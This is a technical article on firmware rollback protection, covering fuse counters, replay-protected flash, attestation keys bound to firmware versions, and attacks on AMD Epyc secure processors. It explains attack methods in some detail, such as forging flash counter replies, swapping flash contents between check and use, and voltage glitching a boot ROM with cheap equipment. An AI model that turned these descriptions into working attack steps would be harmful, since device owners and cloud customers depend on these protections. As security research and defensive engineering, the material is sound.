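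A third fault affected chips from all three manufacturers tested, Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice. When a counter at its highest value received one more request to increase it, it returned to 0. The standard does not specify what should happen when a counter reaches its limit, although a related standard for another type of memory requires the counter to stop. Macronix replied that reaching the limit would take about 680 years at the shortest normal interval between updates. The researchers reached it in four to six weeks by sending requests continuously. An attacker would need the key to do the same, because the flash chip accepts only authenticated requests.

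The manufacturers have responded in different ways:

- AMD confirmed the flaw in its firmware on 17 November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026), it plans fixes for most of the affected chips between November 2026 and February 2027. The researchers told AMD about the two desktops only in November.
- Winbond is considering a change to its hardware but has not promised one.
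- Intel locates the cause in the other company's flash chip and classes its own reuse of the key as a weakness rather than a vulnerability. The researchers agree with that classification, but suggest that Intel return to its older built-in protection on machines with Winbond flash.
- Microsoft will recommend PINs of at least six digits for signing in to Windows. This lengthens the attack without restoring the counter.

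### What carries over to firmware

*Hello Again* is about stored data. The computers ran their normal, validly signed firmware throughout, and the researchers never loaded an older version. They looked for products that use replay-protected counters to store a minimum firmware version and found none, although the counters could be used that way. The study therefore does not show that anyone has downgraded firmware in this way, and it did not test fuses.

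It does show that if a maker kept the minimum version in such a counter, an owner who could forge the counter's value could give the chip a lower minimum. The old firmware would then pass the check. An owner who could suppress increases could keep the minimum from rising.

A return to 0 would do more harm to firmware than to stored data. Stored data must match the counter exactly, so each old copy would work only when the counter reached that copy's value again. Firmware only has to be at or above the minimum, so with a minimum of 0 the chip would accept every version the maker has ever signed.

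The check that AMD left out matters for fuses too, because a chip that does not read a fuse after blowing it may operate as if the minimum had gone up when it has not. After blowing the fuses for the component manifest's minimum, Caliptra's ROM reads them back. An owner cannot put a board between the ROM and fuses on the same chip, but the check still catches a fuse that failed to blow.

AMD's remedy is a firmware update, so it needs rollback protection too. Werling and colleagues point out that an attacker could reinstall the earlier firmware and repeat the attack unless fuses or something similar prevent the rollback. If fuses are used, the replay-protected counter would depend on them for its security.

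The counters also make repairs harder. During the study, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the Framework laptop's flash chip. The researchers could not just swap in a new chip, because the processor would not accept one with a different secret key. Framework offered only to replace the whole board.

### Counters in a security module

A TPM can also be a separate chip with its own protected memory. The TPM standard provides 64-bit counters that can only increase. If the owner deletes a counter and creates another, the new one starts above the highest value that any deleted counter had reached, so the owner cannot use this to return to a low number. The owner may still be able to delete the counter without replacing it, so the boot code has to stop if the counter is missing.

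The module connects to the processor across the circuit board. Werling and colleagues cite earlier attacks that read secrets from this connection or reset the module. A version check that uses the module therefore needs signed replies to fresh challenges, as with flash counters. The checking code also has to run before any firmware the owner could replace. If that code is in the boot ROM, the ROM must include everything needed to communicate with the module, and nobody can patch the ROM afterwards.

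A TPM that runs as firmware inside the processor gives no independent protection, because it keeps its counters in external flash. On the two AMD desktops, an owner who restored the flash chip's contents would probably restore those counters too.

### A server that signs each installation

The maker can also decide at installation time which versions are still acceptable. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how an iPhone or Mac contacts Apple's authorisation server during an update. The device sends measurements of the software it wants to install, its unique identifier and a nonce. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs an authorisation for that device and installation. An old version copied from another device does not work, because its authorisation contains the wrong identifier.

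Apple keeps the list of permitted versions on its server, so it uses up no fuses when it withdraws a version. It can also withdraw one bad release while keeping an older good one, or reverse a mistaken decision. The drawback is that the scheme depends on the server. According to Apple, devices with its own chips must always connect to the company to update, which would be awkward for a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. The server's operator can also refuse to authorise any software, and anyone who steals the signing key can authorise old versions.

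The server controls installation, but an owner with access to the flash memory may be able to bypass it by writing back a copy of the whole memory made before an update. The copy contains the old firmware and a genuine authorisation for that device, so the old firmware will run if the chip checks only the signature and the identifier at startup. To prevent this, the chip has to either request a new authorisation from the server at every start or record which authorisation is the latest in fuses or another store that the owner cannot roll back.

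## Releasing a fix and raising the minimum version

On many chips, installing a fix does not raise the minimum version. Someone has to raise it separately, usually after checking that the new firmware works. Until then, the flawed version still boots, even if nobody can lower the minimum.

### The order of steps

Suppose again that a chip runs firmware with SVN 4 and that the maker learns of a flaw in it.

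1. The maker decides whether the flaw warrants a new SVN.
2. The maker fixes the firmware, sets its SVN to 5 and signs it.
3. The owner installs the new firmware.
4. The owner, or the chip itself, confirms that the new firmware works.
5. The chip raises the minimum in its fuses from 4 to 5.
6. The chip reads the fuses back to confirm that they now hold 5.

Whether to raise the SVN depends on what the flaw allows an attacker to do. NVIDIA raises the SVN of its own firmware based on how critical the flaw is. Espressif, which makes low-cost wireless chips, uses the SVN to group releases by the security fixes they contain, such as withdrawing a certificate. If the owner may be hostile, the maker should judge a flaw by what someone with full control of the machine could do with it.

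There are several ways to confirm that an update works. *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, from PSA Certified, a certification scheme for connected devices, suggests that the device test the update itself or wait for a secure signal from a remote management service. Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes a self-test. If the new firmware passes, the chip updates the version in its fuses. If it fails, the device returns to the previous version and does not start the failed one again. Silicon Labs' *Firmware Fallback with Anti-Rollback* leaves the timing to the product's developer, who calls a separate function to burn the version once the firmware works as expected.

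Operators also need a way to read the stored value. *Firmware Security Version*, part of the oneAPI programming standard that Intel started for accelerators, has one function that reads the version from the fuses and another that sets it.

### The gap between patch and fuse

After the owner installs SVN 5, the chip's minimum is still 4, so the owner can go back to the flawed firmware. The flaw has also become easier to find, because anyone can compare the two releases and see what the maker changed.

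Waiting to raise the minimum version after releasing a fix lets the owner return to SVN 4 if SVN 5 crashes under a real workload. Once the fuses have blown, only a new release from the maker can help. Longer testing reduces the risk of getting stuck on bad firmware, but it also leaves the old flaw exploitable for longer.

Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)* recommends shipping the fix with the old SVN first, then raising the SVN in a second release once the fix has proved reliable. In the example, the fixed firmware would first ship as SVN 4, and the owner could switch between it and the flawed release. Only the second release, with SVN 5, would let the chip block the flawed one. Until then, a verifier that checks only the SVN cannot distinguish the fixed firmware from the flawed firmware.

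If the chip has version-bound keys and the fix already carries SVN 5, the verifier can reduce the exposure by refusing SVN 4 before the fuses blow, although the old firmware can still run. A hostile owner could keep it runnable by never reporting a successful test, so the chip must be able to raise its minimum version without the owner's approval. Caliptra does this for part of its firmware.

### What raises each minimum in Caliptra

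Caliptra-based chips can store four kinds of minimum version in their fuses. Two of them follow the SVN of the installed firmware automatically, and the maker sets the other two separately in each release.

| Minimum version for | What sets the new value | Can the minimum stay below the current SVN? |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | The firmware's SVN | No |
| The bundle with the rest of the chip's firmware | The bundle's SVN | No |
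| The component manifest | A separate field in the manifest | Yes |
| An individual component (optional) | A separate field in the component's entry | Yes |

In its introduction to the specification, CHIPS Alliance describes the minimum as independent of the current SVN. A release could have an SVN of 10 and a minimum of 7, which would let the owner return to releases with SVNs 7 to 9. The detailed rules allow this only for the component manifest and individual components. For a bundle with SVN 10, the chip raises the bundle's minimum to 10 as soon as it has authenticated it.

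This gives a hostile owner almost no time to roll back after installing the bundle, but it also leaves no trial period. If the new bundle malfunctions despite its valid signature, the chip already rejects the previous one, and the owner has to wait for a corrected release with an SVN of at least 10. A maker that wants a trial period can use Espressif's method and ship the fix under the old SVN first.

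The maker can raise an individual component's minimum SVN over two releases. Suppose a fix raises the power-management firmware from SVN 4 to SVN 5. The first release can carry SVN 5 with a minimum of 4, and the next can keep the same firmware and set the minimum to 5. If the manifest sets the minimum to 0, the chip leaves the fuses unchanged. The chip rejects any entry whose minimum is higher than the entry's own SVN, so a release cannot set a minimum that blocks its own firmware.

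To catch mistakes before the chip installs an update, the control unit's running firmware also compares the SVNs in the new bundle with the fuses and rejects a downgrade before the restart. If the maker has supplied code for reading a component's SVN from its file, the control unit compares that number with the one in the manifest and rejects the bundle if they differ.

### Why only ROM code blows the fuses

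The running firmware can check an update but never blows a version fuse. When Caliptra authenticates an image with a higher SVN than the fuses hold, it requests that the control unit's ROM raise the minimum. The ROM also raises the minimums requested in the component manifest before handing control to the updatable firmware.

CHIPS Alliance chose this order so that an attacker who takes over the running firmware cannot set a new minimum, which could otherwise be raised above every existing release to make the chip useless. The ROM accepts a new minimum only from files the maker has signed. The order also makes it harder for an owner to block an increase, because the ROM acts before any flawed firmware could interfere.

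The ROM reads back the component manifest's minimum, but the specification does not list a read-back for individual components. If a fuse fails to blow, however, the requested minimum is still higher than the stored one, so the ROM tries again at the next start.

The ROM does not raise any minimum version if someone has blown the fuse that disables rollback protection. CHIPS Alliance intends this fuse for development and manufacturing, and recommends that the ROM check the chip's life-cycle stage to keep anyone from using the fuse on finished products.

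### NVIDIA's DRIVE ratchet

NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for cars use a different arrangement, which NVIDIA calls ratcheting. According to NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, the minimum version for NVIDIA's own firmware is the sum of two levels, each with its own fuses.

NVIDIA burns the factory fuses on its production line, and software cannot change them. For MB1, an early bootloader, they hold a 7-bit binary number from 0 to 127. Binary works because NVIDIA writes the number only once. The field fuses are a 32-bit thermometer counter that boot software can raise after the chip leaves the factory.

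With this arrangement, NVIDIA can build protection into new chips. A chip with a factory level of 3 rejects version 2 from its first day, even if its owner never installs an update. An older chip with a factory level of 0 needs three field fuses for the same protection. The car computer manufacturer's own firmware has only field fuses.

DRIVE computers can hold two copies of their boot firmware, in slots A and B, so that one can take over if the other fails. When the running firmware's version is higher than the minimum, the bootloader may raise the minimum, but only to the lower of the two slots' versions. The table shows an example for a chip with a factory level of 3 and a field level of 2, so its minimum is 5.

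| Firmware on the chip | Result | Minimum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An image at version 4 | The chip refuses it | 5 |
| An image at version 5 | The chip boots it | 5 |
| Slot A at 6, slot B at 5 | The chip boots slot A and blows no fuse | 5 |
| Slot A at 6, slot B at 6 | The chip boots slot A and blows one field fuse | 6 |

The rule keeps the spare copy usable, since a minimum of 6 would block the version 5 copy in slot B. It also lets a hostile owner easily prevent an increase in the minimum by updating only one slot. NVIDIA applies the same rule to the Jetson Orin's configuration table.

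### The opt-in fuse and other conditions

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* for DRIVE OS 5.1, an earlier release of the software, gives two conditions for raising the minimum version besides having two up-to-date slots. The company building the product must have blown an opt-in fuse, and two supply voltages and the chip's temperature must be suitable for blowing fuses.

If the opt-in fuse is intact, the bootloader does not raise the minimum version. NVIDIA notes that only software enforces this rule. An attacker who controls the bootloader could therefore ignore the fuse and either raise the minimum on a device whose maker never opted in or leave it unchanged on one whose maker did.

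If a voltage or the temperature is unsuitable for burning the fuses, the computer starts normally and tries again at the next start. This makes sense in a car, which should still start on a cold morning. But an owner who controls the power supply and cooling may be able to keep the conditions unsuitable indefinitely.

The bootloader tells the operating system whether an increase in the minimum version succeeded or failed, and also reports when the opt-in fuse is intact or when one of the slots already matches the fuses. An honest operator can use this report to find devices whose minimum has not risen. A remote verifier should not rely on the report unless it is signed, because a hostile owner controls the operating system that passes it on.

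Unlike Caliptra, DRIVE relies on updatable firmware to blow the fuses, so a flaw in the bootloader could let an attacker misuse them. NVIDIA limits the risk by having the bootloader lock fuse programming before it starts the operating system's kernel. The lock applies only if a separate fuse has been blown to put the chip in its security mode.

In the August 2026 update of *Version Control and Anti-Rollback* for DriveOS 7, NVIDIA still includes the opt-in fuse and still adds the factory and field levels together.

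### Fixes that leave the old version bootable

A maker can fix a flaw but forget to raise the security version number (SVN), as most of the phone vendors in Busch and colleagues' study did with their trusted applications. The flawed firmware and the fix then have the same SVN, so any minimum that blocks one also blocks the other.

The maker can also raise the SVN without raising the minimum. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback* describes a scheme for the company's processors in which the product's developer must write the new version into the firmware's header and then separately store it in one-time-programmable memory. If the developer forgets the second step, the new firmware still boots, so nothing appears to be wrong.

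On the Jetson Orin, a developer who fixes a component in the configuration table must raise both the component's version and the table's version. If the developer forgets to raise the table's version, an owner can restore the old table and component together, even on a device with the opt-in fuse blown.

A test on a finished device would catch all of these mistakes. After the release, the maker installs the fix, finishes raising the minimum version, and then tries to boot the previous signed version, which the device should refuse. Checking only that the new version boots would miss these mistakes.

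### Checking one copy and running another

A chip can have the right SVN in its firmware and the right minimum in its fuses and still run old firmware. This happened on Espressif's ESP32 chips because of a vulnerability in the bootloader of the company's development software (OSV, *CVE-2024-28183*, 2024).

The bootloader read the application's SVN from flash memory and compared it with the minimum in the fuses. It then read the application from flash again to run it. An attacker with physical control of the flash could change its contents between the two reads, so that the bootloader approved a new version but ran an old one. In a demonstration on an emulated chip, the chip ran an application with SVN 0 even though the fuses held a minimum of 10.

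Engineers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use. Neither the fuses nor the signature had failed. Encrypting the flash did not help, because an attacker could reuse an old encrypted copy from the same device and the chip could still decrypt it.

Espressif fixed the flaw in versions 4.4.7 and 5.2.1 of its software. The general remedy is to copy the firmware into memory the attacker cannot change, then check and run that copy. Caliptra's control unit follows this order with its own firmware, looking for the component manifest only after the firmware is in the chip's working memory.

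OSV gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.1 out of 10. The score reflects the attacker's need for physical access, which is an obstacle for a stranger but not for the device's owner. A maker that used such scores to decide which flaws warrant a new SVN would underrate the ones most useful to a hostile owner.

DRIVE has a related weakness in the firmware for some of the chip's small internal processors, which NVIDIA calls Falcons. This firmware checks its own version against the fuses after it has started. In the DRIVE OS 5 documentation, NVIDIA had not yet determined how the loader would check the version first. A self-check is weaker than a check by the loader because old firmware must start before the check can reject it, and releases that predate the self-check don't include it.

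### A minimum raised too far

Setting the minimum too high can make good firmware unusable. If a maker sets a component's minimum to 8 when it meant 5, every release of that component below 8 stops booting. The replacement may differ from the SVN 5 release only in its number, but the maker still has to sign it and deliver it to chips that may no longer start normally.

An attacker could do the same thing deliberately. In the DRIVE example, an attacker who blew all 32 field fuses would raise the minimum version to 35, the factory level of 3 plus 32. To get the computer working again, NVIDIA would have to sign firmware with a version of at least 35. Even then, the chip would have no field fuses left to block firmware with flaws found later. NVIDIA says it locks the fuses before the kernel starts to prevent such malicious increases.

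An owner gains little by disabling their own chip, so malicious increases to the minimum version are mainly a threat from intruders. A scheme meant for hostile owners still has to account for such increases, because if the chip accepts requests to raise its minimum without the owner's approval, those requests must be as hard to forge as the firmware itself.

### Keeping a way back

PSA Certified says devices should allow a return to older firmware for recovery, but only with authorisation. According to the NIST guidance it quotes, some organisations want to be able to undo an update that breaks an important application, while others want to rule out any return to a vulnerable version.

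Google's May 2025 update for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series raised the minimum bootloader version. Afterwards the phones could not run older builds of Android 15, as Google warned on its download page. Like DRIVE, these phones have two slots, and the update left an older bootloader in the inactive one. If the owner then installed a build that failed to start, the phone would switch to the inactive slot, reject the old bootloader there, and become unbootable.

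Google told people installing the update by hand to start the phone successfully once and then install the full update again, so that both slots held a bootable copy. NVIDIA's rule, which raises the minimum version only when both slots are ready, would have avoided the problem but left the vulnerable bootloader usable for longer. A manufacturer could get most of both benefits by automatically updating the second slot as soon as the first has started successfully, then immediately raising the minimum.

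A year later, Google issued a nearly identical warning about the May 2026 update for the Pixel 10 series, which 9to5Google quotes. According to Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026), users also complained that phones could become unrecoverable if an installation failed partway. Google's staff have recovery tools or signed recovery images for such cases, but the company does not give them to users.

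In January 2026, some OnePlus phones stopped working after their owners tried to install older or unofficial software. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) had reported that recent updates added permanent, hardware-level rollback protection. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), OnePlus then said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next routine update. Owners whose phones no longer started had to contact customer support.

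The two accounts of the OnePlus change are hard to reconcile. If the update blew fuses, a later update could not restore them. OnePlus could still have made some downgrades possible by re-signing older software with a higher SVN, or the downgrade block may not have used fuses. Google's notices do not mention fuses either. The phone cases are therefore good evidence of what happens when the minimum version rises, wherever it is stored, but they do not establish that these updates blew fuses.

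The reports also come mostly from people who install software by hand, and none counts the phones that failed. They are a reason to prepare a recovery path before raising the minimum version, but not to leave the flawed version bootable. The maker can sign a recovery image with the new SVN and make it available in advance. An owner whose update fails can then repair the chip without reinstalling the flawed version.

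## Tying attestation keys to the firmware version

Version-bound keys stop old firmware from signing as new firmware, even on a chip that still boots the old version.

AMD introduced attestation keys tied to the firmware version with Milan, its third series of Epyc processors. Milan was also the first to support SEV-SNP, which isolates a customer's virtual machine from the cloud provider's software. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the VCEK as a private key unique to each chip running a specific TCB version. The details of how the chip derives it come mainly from *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* by Shen and Qin (2026), who reverse-engineered Milan's firmware.

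### A chain of hashes

The derivation relies on a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If a chip hashes a secret, then hashes the result, and so on, it produces a chain of values. Anyone who holds one value can compute all the later ones but none of the earlier ones.

AMD's chain starts from the root seed. Each SVN is an 8-bit number, so the highest possible value is 255. Before starting the next program, the boot ROM hashes the root seed 255 − v times, where v is that program's SVN. The program then receives the result, though this omits some details of how the chip passes it on.

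| Firmware's SVN | Times the chip hashes the root seed | Versions whose seeds this firmware can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 | 0 to 255 |
| 6 | 249 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | 250 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 251 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 | 255 | 0 only |

In the running example, firmware at SVN 5 can hash its seed once to get the seed for SVN 4. Firmware at SVN 4 would have to reverse the hash to get the seed for SVN 5.

The number of hashes has to fall as the SVN rises. If the chip hashed the root seed v times for SVN v, firmware at SVN 4 could compute the seed for SVN 5 with one more hash, and the scheme would give no protection. The designer also has to fix the highest SVN in advance, because every count starts from it. A chain that allows 255 increases would last almost 64 years at one increase a quarter. Unlike a longer fuse counter, a longer chain takes up no extra space on the chip, though it needs a little more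 computing at startup.

An owner who steals the key for SVN 4 cannot pass off a report as coming from SVN 5, because the signature does not match AMD's certificate for SVN 5. The chain does not protect older versions from a flaw in newer firmware. If SVN 4 is sound but SVN 5 introduces a flaw, an owner who extracts the seed for SVN 5 can hash it once and sign as SVN 4. The verifier therefore cannot respond by trusting only SVN 4 and has to wait for SVN 6.

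According to Shen and Qin, AMD deliberately uses newer firmware's ability to compute older keys. In AMD's slides, the version a chip runs can differ from the version it reports to customers, so a server can run SVN 5 and sign as SVN 4. The firmware can also use this ability to move secrets from an earlier version to the current one, according to documentation from enclaive, which sells confidential-computing software. A valid signature with the SVN 4 key therefore shows that the firmware's SVN was at least 4, provided that nobody has stolen the key.

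### Passing the chain through several layers

An attestation report from Milan depends on a boot ROM and three updatable layers above it, according to Shen and Qin. The layers are the bootloader, the SEV firmware that handles attestation, and the microcode that controls the main processor cores. Each layer has its own SVN, and the chip uses all three SVNs to derive the key.

1. The boot ROM hashes the root seed according to the bootloader's SVN. It puts a block of zeros in front of the result and hashes it once more to make the bootloader's seed. It then locks the root seed and erases the values for higher SVNs.
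2. The bootloader starts a new chain from its own seed and hashes it according to the SEV firmware's SVN. It adds the zeros and hashes again to make the SEV firmware's seed.
3. The same procedure with the microcode's SVN gives the final seed.

The zeros keep each layer's hash chain separate. Without them, each layer would continue hashing where the previous one stopped, and the key would depend only on the total number of hashes. A bootloader at SVN 5 with SEV firmware at SVN 3 would need 250 + 252 = 502 hashes, and a bootloader at SVN 4 with SEV firmware at SVN 4 would need 251 + 251 = 502. The two combinations would share a key, so an owner with the older bootloader could pass it off as the newer one.

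A flaw in an early layer does more damage than one in a late layer. An attacker who controls the bootloader at SVN 5 has the starting point of the next chain, and can compute seeds for every SVN of the SEV firmware and microcode, including versions that AMD has not written yet. The attacker cannot sign as bootloader SVN 6. A verifier therefore needs a separate minimum for each component, because an attacker who controls a flawed bootloader can claim any SVN for the later layers.

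SVN 255, the top of the chain, needs particular care. Under the simple formula, an image that the chip accepts at SVN 255 receives the root seed itself, because 255 − 255 is 0. In the algorithm that Shen and Qin print, each layer instead receives the padded hash for its own SVN and the unpadded chain value one step below it, which it needs to compute older keys. An image at SVN 255 would therefore get the padded hash of the root seed and the root seed hashed once. These two values are as useful to a forger as the root seed, because the forger can use them to compute the keys for every version from 0 to 255.

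### AMD's certificates

A version-bound key needs a certificate that states the version. AMD runs a server that generates one on request for a given chip and set of SVNs. For Milan, the certificate lists four SVNs, while Shen and Qin describe three layers, because AMD counts the security processor's operating system separately. Turin, a later series, has a fifth. The server accepts values up to 255 for microcode but only up to 127 for the other components, so most of the SVNs can use only about half of their 8-bit range.

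Operators can request certificates for SVNs higher than any released so far and store the certificates before an update arrives, although AMD lists an SVN above the latest release as an error elsewhere in the same document. To certify a key that the chip has never derived, AMD must be able to compute the key independently. Storing all the public keys in advance is hardly practical, since the permitted SVNs for Milan allow about 537 million combinations per chip. AMD therefore probably keeps each chip's seed or an equivalent secret, which an attacker could steal from AMD instead of from the chip.

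Cloud providers can use another key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). Its chain starts from a seed that AMD keeps for each provider instead of one stored in the processor. AMD supplies the provider with "hash sticks" (*Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition*, 2023), which the chip's VCEK protects while they are loaded into the chip. A stolen VCEK could therefore put the provider's key at risk too.

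### Intel's processor and enclave versions

Intel's SGX protects small programs called enclaves from the rest of the machine. An enclave can request a key that depends on a secret in the chip, the processor's SVN and the enclave's own SVN. The processor provides keys for the current SVNs or earlier ones, but rejects requests for later ones. An enclave at SVN 5 can therefore open data encrypted at SVN 4, but not the other way round.

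For attestation, one of Intel's own enclaves obtains a key that depends on the processor's SVN and the enclave's SVN. The enclave uses this key to certify the keys that sign reports, and Intel issues a certificate for it at each combination of the two SVNs. TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, uses the same arrangement. As with AMD, a key from an old version cannot be presented as a key from a newer one, and newer software can still obtain older keys.

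### Hashing the firmware itself

A chip can also derive its key from the firmware's contents. In the Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), the chip combines its root seed with a hash of the next program to run and derives a key from the result. Changing even one bit of the program therefore changes the key.

In its ROM specification for Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance describes one implementation in full.

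1. The ROM derives an identity key from the root seed, then erases its working copy of the seed. The maker can certify this identity during manufacture.
2. The ROM mixes in a random value that the owner stored in the fuses, and derives a second identity key.
3. It combines the result with a record of what it is about to start. The record covers the hash of the first updatable program, the firmware's SVN, the minimum version in the fuses, and whether debugging is on or rollback protection off.
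4. It derives a new attestation key from this combination, signs a certificate for it with the second identity key, and erases that identity's private key before the firmware starts.

If the owner reinstalls SVN 4, the record changes and the firmware gets a different key. The record also includes the fuses, so raising the chip's minimum version from 4 to 5 changes the key at the next full restart, even if the firmware stays the same.

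A Caliptra chip signs the certificate itself, so it doesn't need to contact a server to certify firmware that its maker wrote years after selling the chip. AMD's scheme needs a new certificate from the company whenever a chip's SVNs change. But a Caliptra chip would also certify flawed firmware, so the verifier has to read the certificate to find out which version it describes.

### What an update does to each kind of key

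Suppose a maker publishes three releases, and the last one only corrects an error in a log file. An attacker alters a copy of release 1.1 and gets it past the signature check.

| Firmware | SVN | Key derived from the SVN | Key derived from the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0 | 4 | Key for SVN 4 | Key A |
| Release 1.1, which fixes a security flaw | 5 | Key for SVN 5 | Key B |
| Release 1.2, which corrects the log file | 5 | Key for SVN 5 | Key C |
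| Altered copy of release 1.1 | 5 | Key for SVN 5 | Key D |

Keys derived from the SVN are easier to manage. Releases 1.1 and 1.2 share a key and a certificate, so an operator can install 1.2 or go back to 1.1 without notifying anyone. But the altered copy also gets the same key as the genuine release, and flawed firmware gets the same key as the fixed release if the maker forgets to raise the SVN.

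Keys derived from the contents expose both problems, as long as the ROM still measures the firmware correctly. However, every release needs a new certificate, and the verifier needs an up-to-date list of acceptable hashes. A verifier can accept SVN 5 and above, but hashes have no order, so it can't tell which of keys A, B and C is newest. Release 1.2 also can't compute the key of release 1.1, so if the chip encrypted stored data with such a key, it couldn't decrypt that data after an update.

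Designers often avoid this last problem by using both methods. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, part of an open-source design for a security chip, has the chip derive a pair of keys at each boot stage. The attestation key depends on a hash of the code, while the key for encrypting stored data depends on a tag in the signed firmware that the maker can keep the same across releases.

OpenTitan can also add a version number to its data keys. The boot code reads the highest permitted key version from the signed firmware and locks it into a register, and the hardware compares each key request with that limit. This resembles SGX more than AMD's hash chain. The comparison has to work every time, because the hardware keeps a root key that could produce the newer keys. With a hash chain, the boot ROM erases the newer values before the old firmware starts, so a later error cannot reveal them.

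For data that must survive updates, CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra a key ladder, a hash chain much like AMD's. The ROM starts from a secret and applies a one-way function once for each step between the maximum SVN and the current one. Suppose a chip starts with SVN 5, then updates to SVN 4 and back to SVN 5 without a full restart. The ROM moved one step down the ladder for SVN 4 and cannot move back up, because it has already erased the starting secret. Until the chip restarts fully, it gets only the keys for SVN 4 and below. Firmware that an attacker may have tampered with through SVN 4 therefore cannot get the newer data keys just by changing its version number.

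### TPM keys limited by firmware

Until recently, the TPM standard had neither kind of key. A TPM's maker typically certifies an endorsement key, which stays the same when the TPM's firmware changes. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices*, users could therefore only assume that the TPM was working correctly.

In March 2024, version 1.83 of the standard added two kinds of restricted keys and other objects: firmware-limited objects, which depend on the exact firmware, and SVN-limited objects, which depend on the firmware's security version number (SVN). The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists version 185, from March 2026, as the current version.

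The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) explains how a firmware-limited endorsement key works in a TPM with a bootloader and updatable firmware. When the firmware changes, the TPM automatically replaces the key, and the bootloader certifies the new one. The certificate includes the firmware version, so a verifier needs no further steps to find it.

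Many TPMs lack this feature, and the same guidance describes a substitute for them. The verifier encrypts a temporary key so that only the holder of the endorsement key can decrypt it. The TPM uses the temporary key to authenticate a statement that includes its firmware version, and the verifier can check that version against a list of versions it distrusts. This helps an honest operator discover that an update never took effect. It is weak against a hostile owner because the endorsement key stays the same across firmware versions. If old firmware leaks that key, the owner can decrypt the temporary key on an ordinary computer and claim any version, as with AMD's Naples processors. The Trusted Computing Group left rollback protection out of the guidance.

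### Conditions for the keys to work

All these schemes still depend on the secrecy of the root seed, which a firmware update cannot change. AMD intended only the boot ROM to use the seed, but Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan processors using software alone. Milan keeps the older fixed key to support earlier kinds of protected virtual machine, but that key does not sign SEV-SNP reports.

Keys derived from the SVN also rely on the chip to enforce that number correctly and on the maker to sign the right one. Suppose a maker signs a release as SVN 30 instead of 3, and the release has a flaw that exposes its seed. An owner who installs it can then compute the keys for every version up to 30. Even after the maker fixes the flaw, no report from that chip is trustworthy until its firmware reaches SVN 31.

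The verifier still has to reject keys for versions below its minimum, because those keys' certificates remain genuine. AMD makes its certificates valid for seven years and gives them all the serial number zero. Ordinary revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so they cannot single out a key stolen from one chip. The verifier can instead raise its minimum above the flawed version, but this also shuts out honest owners until they install the fix.

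## Attacks on AMD server processors, 2019 to 2026

Researchers have attacked AMD's Epyc server processors repeatedly since 2019, and AMD has redesigned the attestation keys between attacks. Most of these attacks target the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm processor inside each Epyc chip. It starts before the main cores, manages the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines, and signs attestation reports. AMD calls the protection for virtual machines SEV. The SEV-SNP version arrived with Milan, the third Epyc series.

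### The fixed key on Naples

In 2019, Buhren and colleagues copied the attestation keys of three first-generation (Naples) processors. They relied on two design faults, one of which was that the boot ROM ran any firmware with AMD's signature. This let them load an older version of the security processor's operating system that did not properly check the signatures of the programs it loaded. AMD had fixed this flaw in newer versions, but the ROM could not distinguish them from flawed ones, and AMD confirmed that no firmware update can change the ROM.

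The other fault was that the chip derived the key from a secret in its fuses without using the firmware version. After the ROM had finished running, the operating system and the SEV firmware running on top of it could still read that secret. A flaw in either one therefore exposed a key that lasts as long as the processor.

AMD had several possible remedies, but none of them could restore a customer's trust in a Naples chip.

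| Remedy | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| Release fixed firmware | The owner could put the old version back |
| Make the chip check firmware against a different signing key | A copied attestation key stayed valid, and customers could not confirm that the chip had switched |
| Revoke the certificates of stolen keys | AMD could act only on thefts it knew about |
| Let customers require a minimum version of the firmware's interface | Modified firmware could report any version |

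The researchers sent AMD the three keys so that it could revoke their certificates. They also described how a dishonest cloud provider could use such a key to run a customer's virtual machine on ordinary hardware without encryption while still charging for the protection. The provider would save money because it could read its customers' memory and store identical pages only once. One key extracted from any Naples chip would be enough, because the key doesn't have to come from the server that hosts the customer.

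Buhren and colleagues also installed modified SEV firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging, and used the debugging functions to read encrypted memory. The attack requires installing the modified firmware on the customer's own server, which the missing version check made possible even if the server had been fully patched.

Buhren and colleagues proposed binding keys to firmware versions, so that a key stolen from old firmware could not be used to deceive a customer who requires newer firmware. AMD could also stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws.

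AMD adopted such keys for Milan. They work only if the hardware blocks all access to the secret once the ROM has used it. Milan's hardware blocks reads but not writes, which became important in 2026.

### The voltage attack of 2021

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked the boot ROM. They knew of no firmware flaw in the two newer series, Rome and Milan, like the one on Naples, so they looked for a method that did not need one. They briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage, which can make it skip an instruction or compute a wrong result. If this happens during a security check, the check may pass when it should fail.

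The researchers attacked a check at the start of the boot process, when the ROM loads AMD's public key from flash memory and compares the key's hash with one stored in the ROM. They replaced AMD's key with their own and disturbed the voltage during the comparison. When the ROM wrongly accepted their key, the chip ran whatever firmware they had signed.

The special equipment was a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. An attacker also has to solder wires to the motherboard, but the microcontroller is small enough to stay inside a closed server. The researchers tested one processor from each series that supported SEV at the time.

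| Processor | Series | Successes in all attempts | Successes after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 | Naples (Zen 1) | 144 of 110,382 (0.13%) | 36 of 18,309 (0.20%) |
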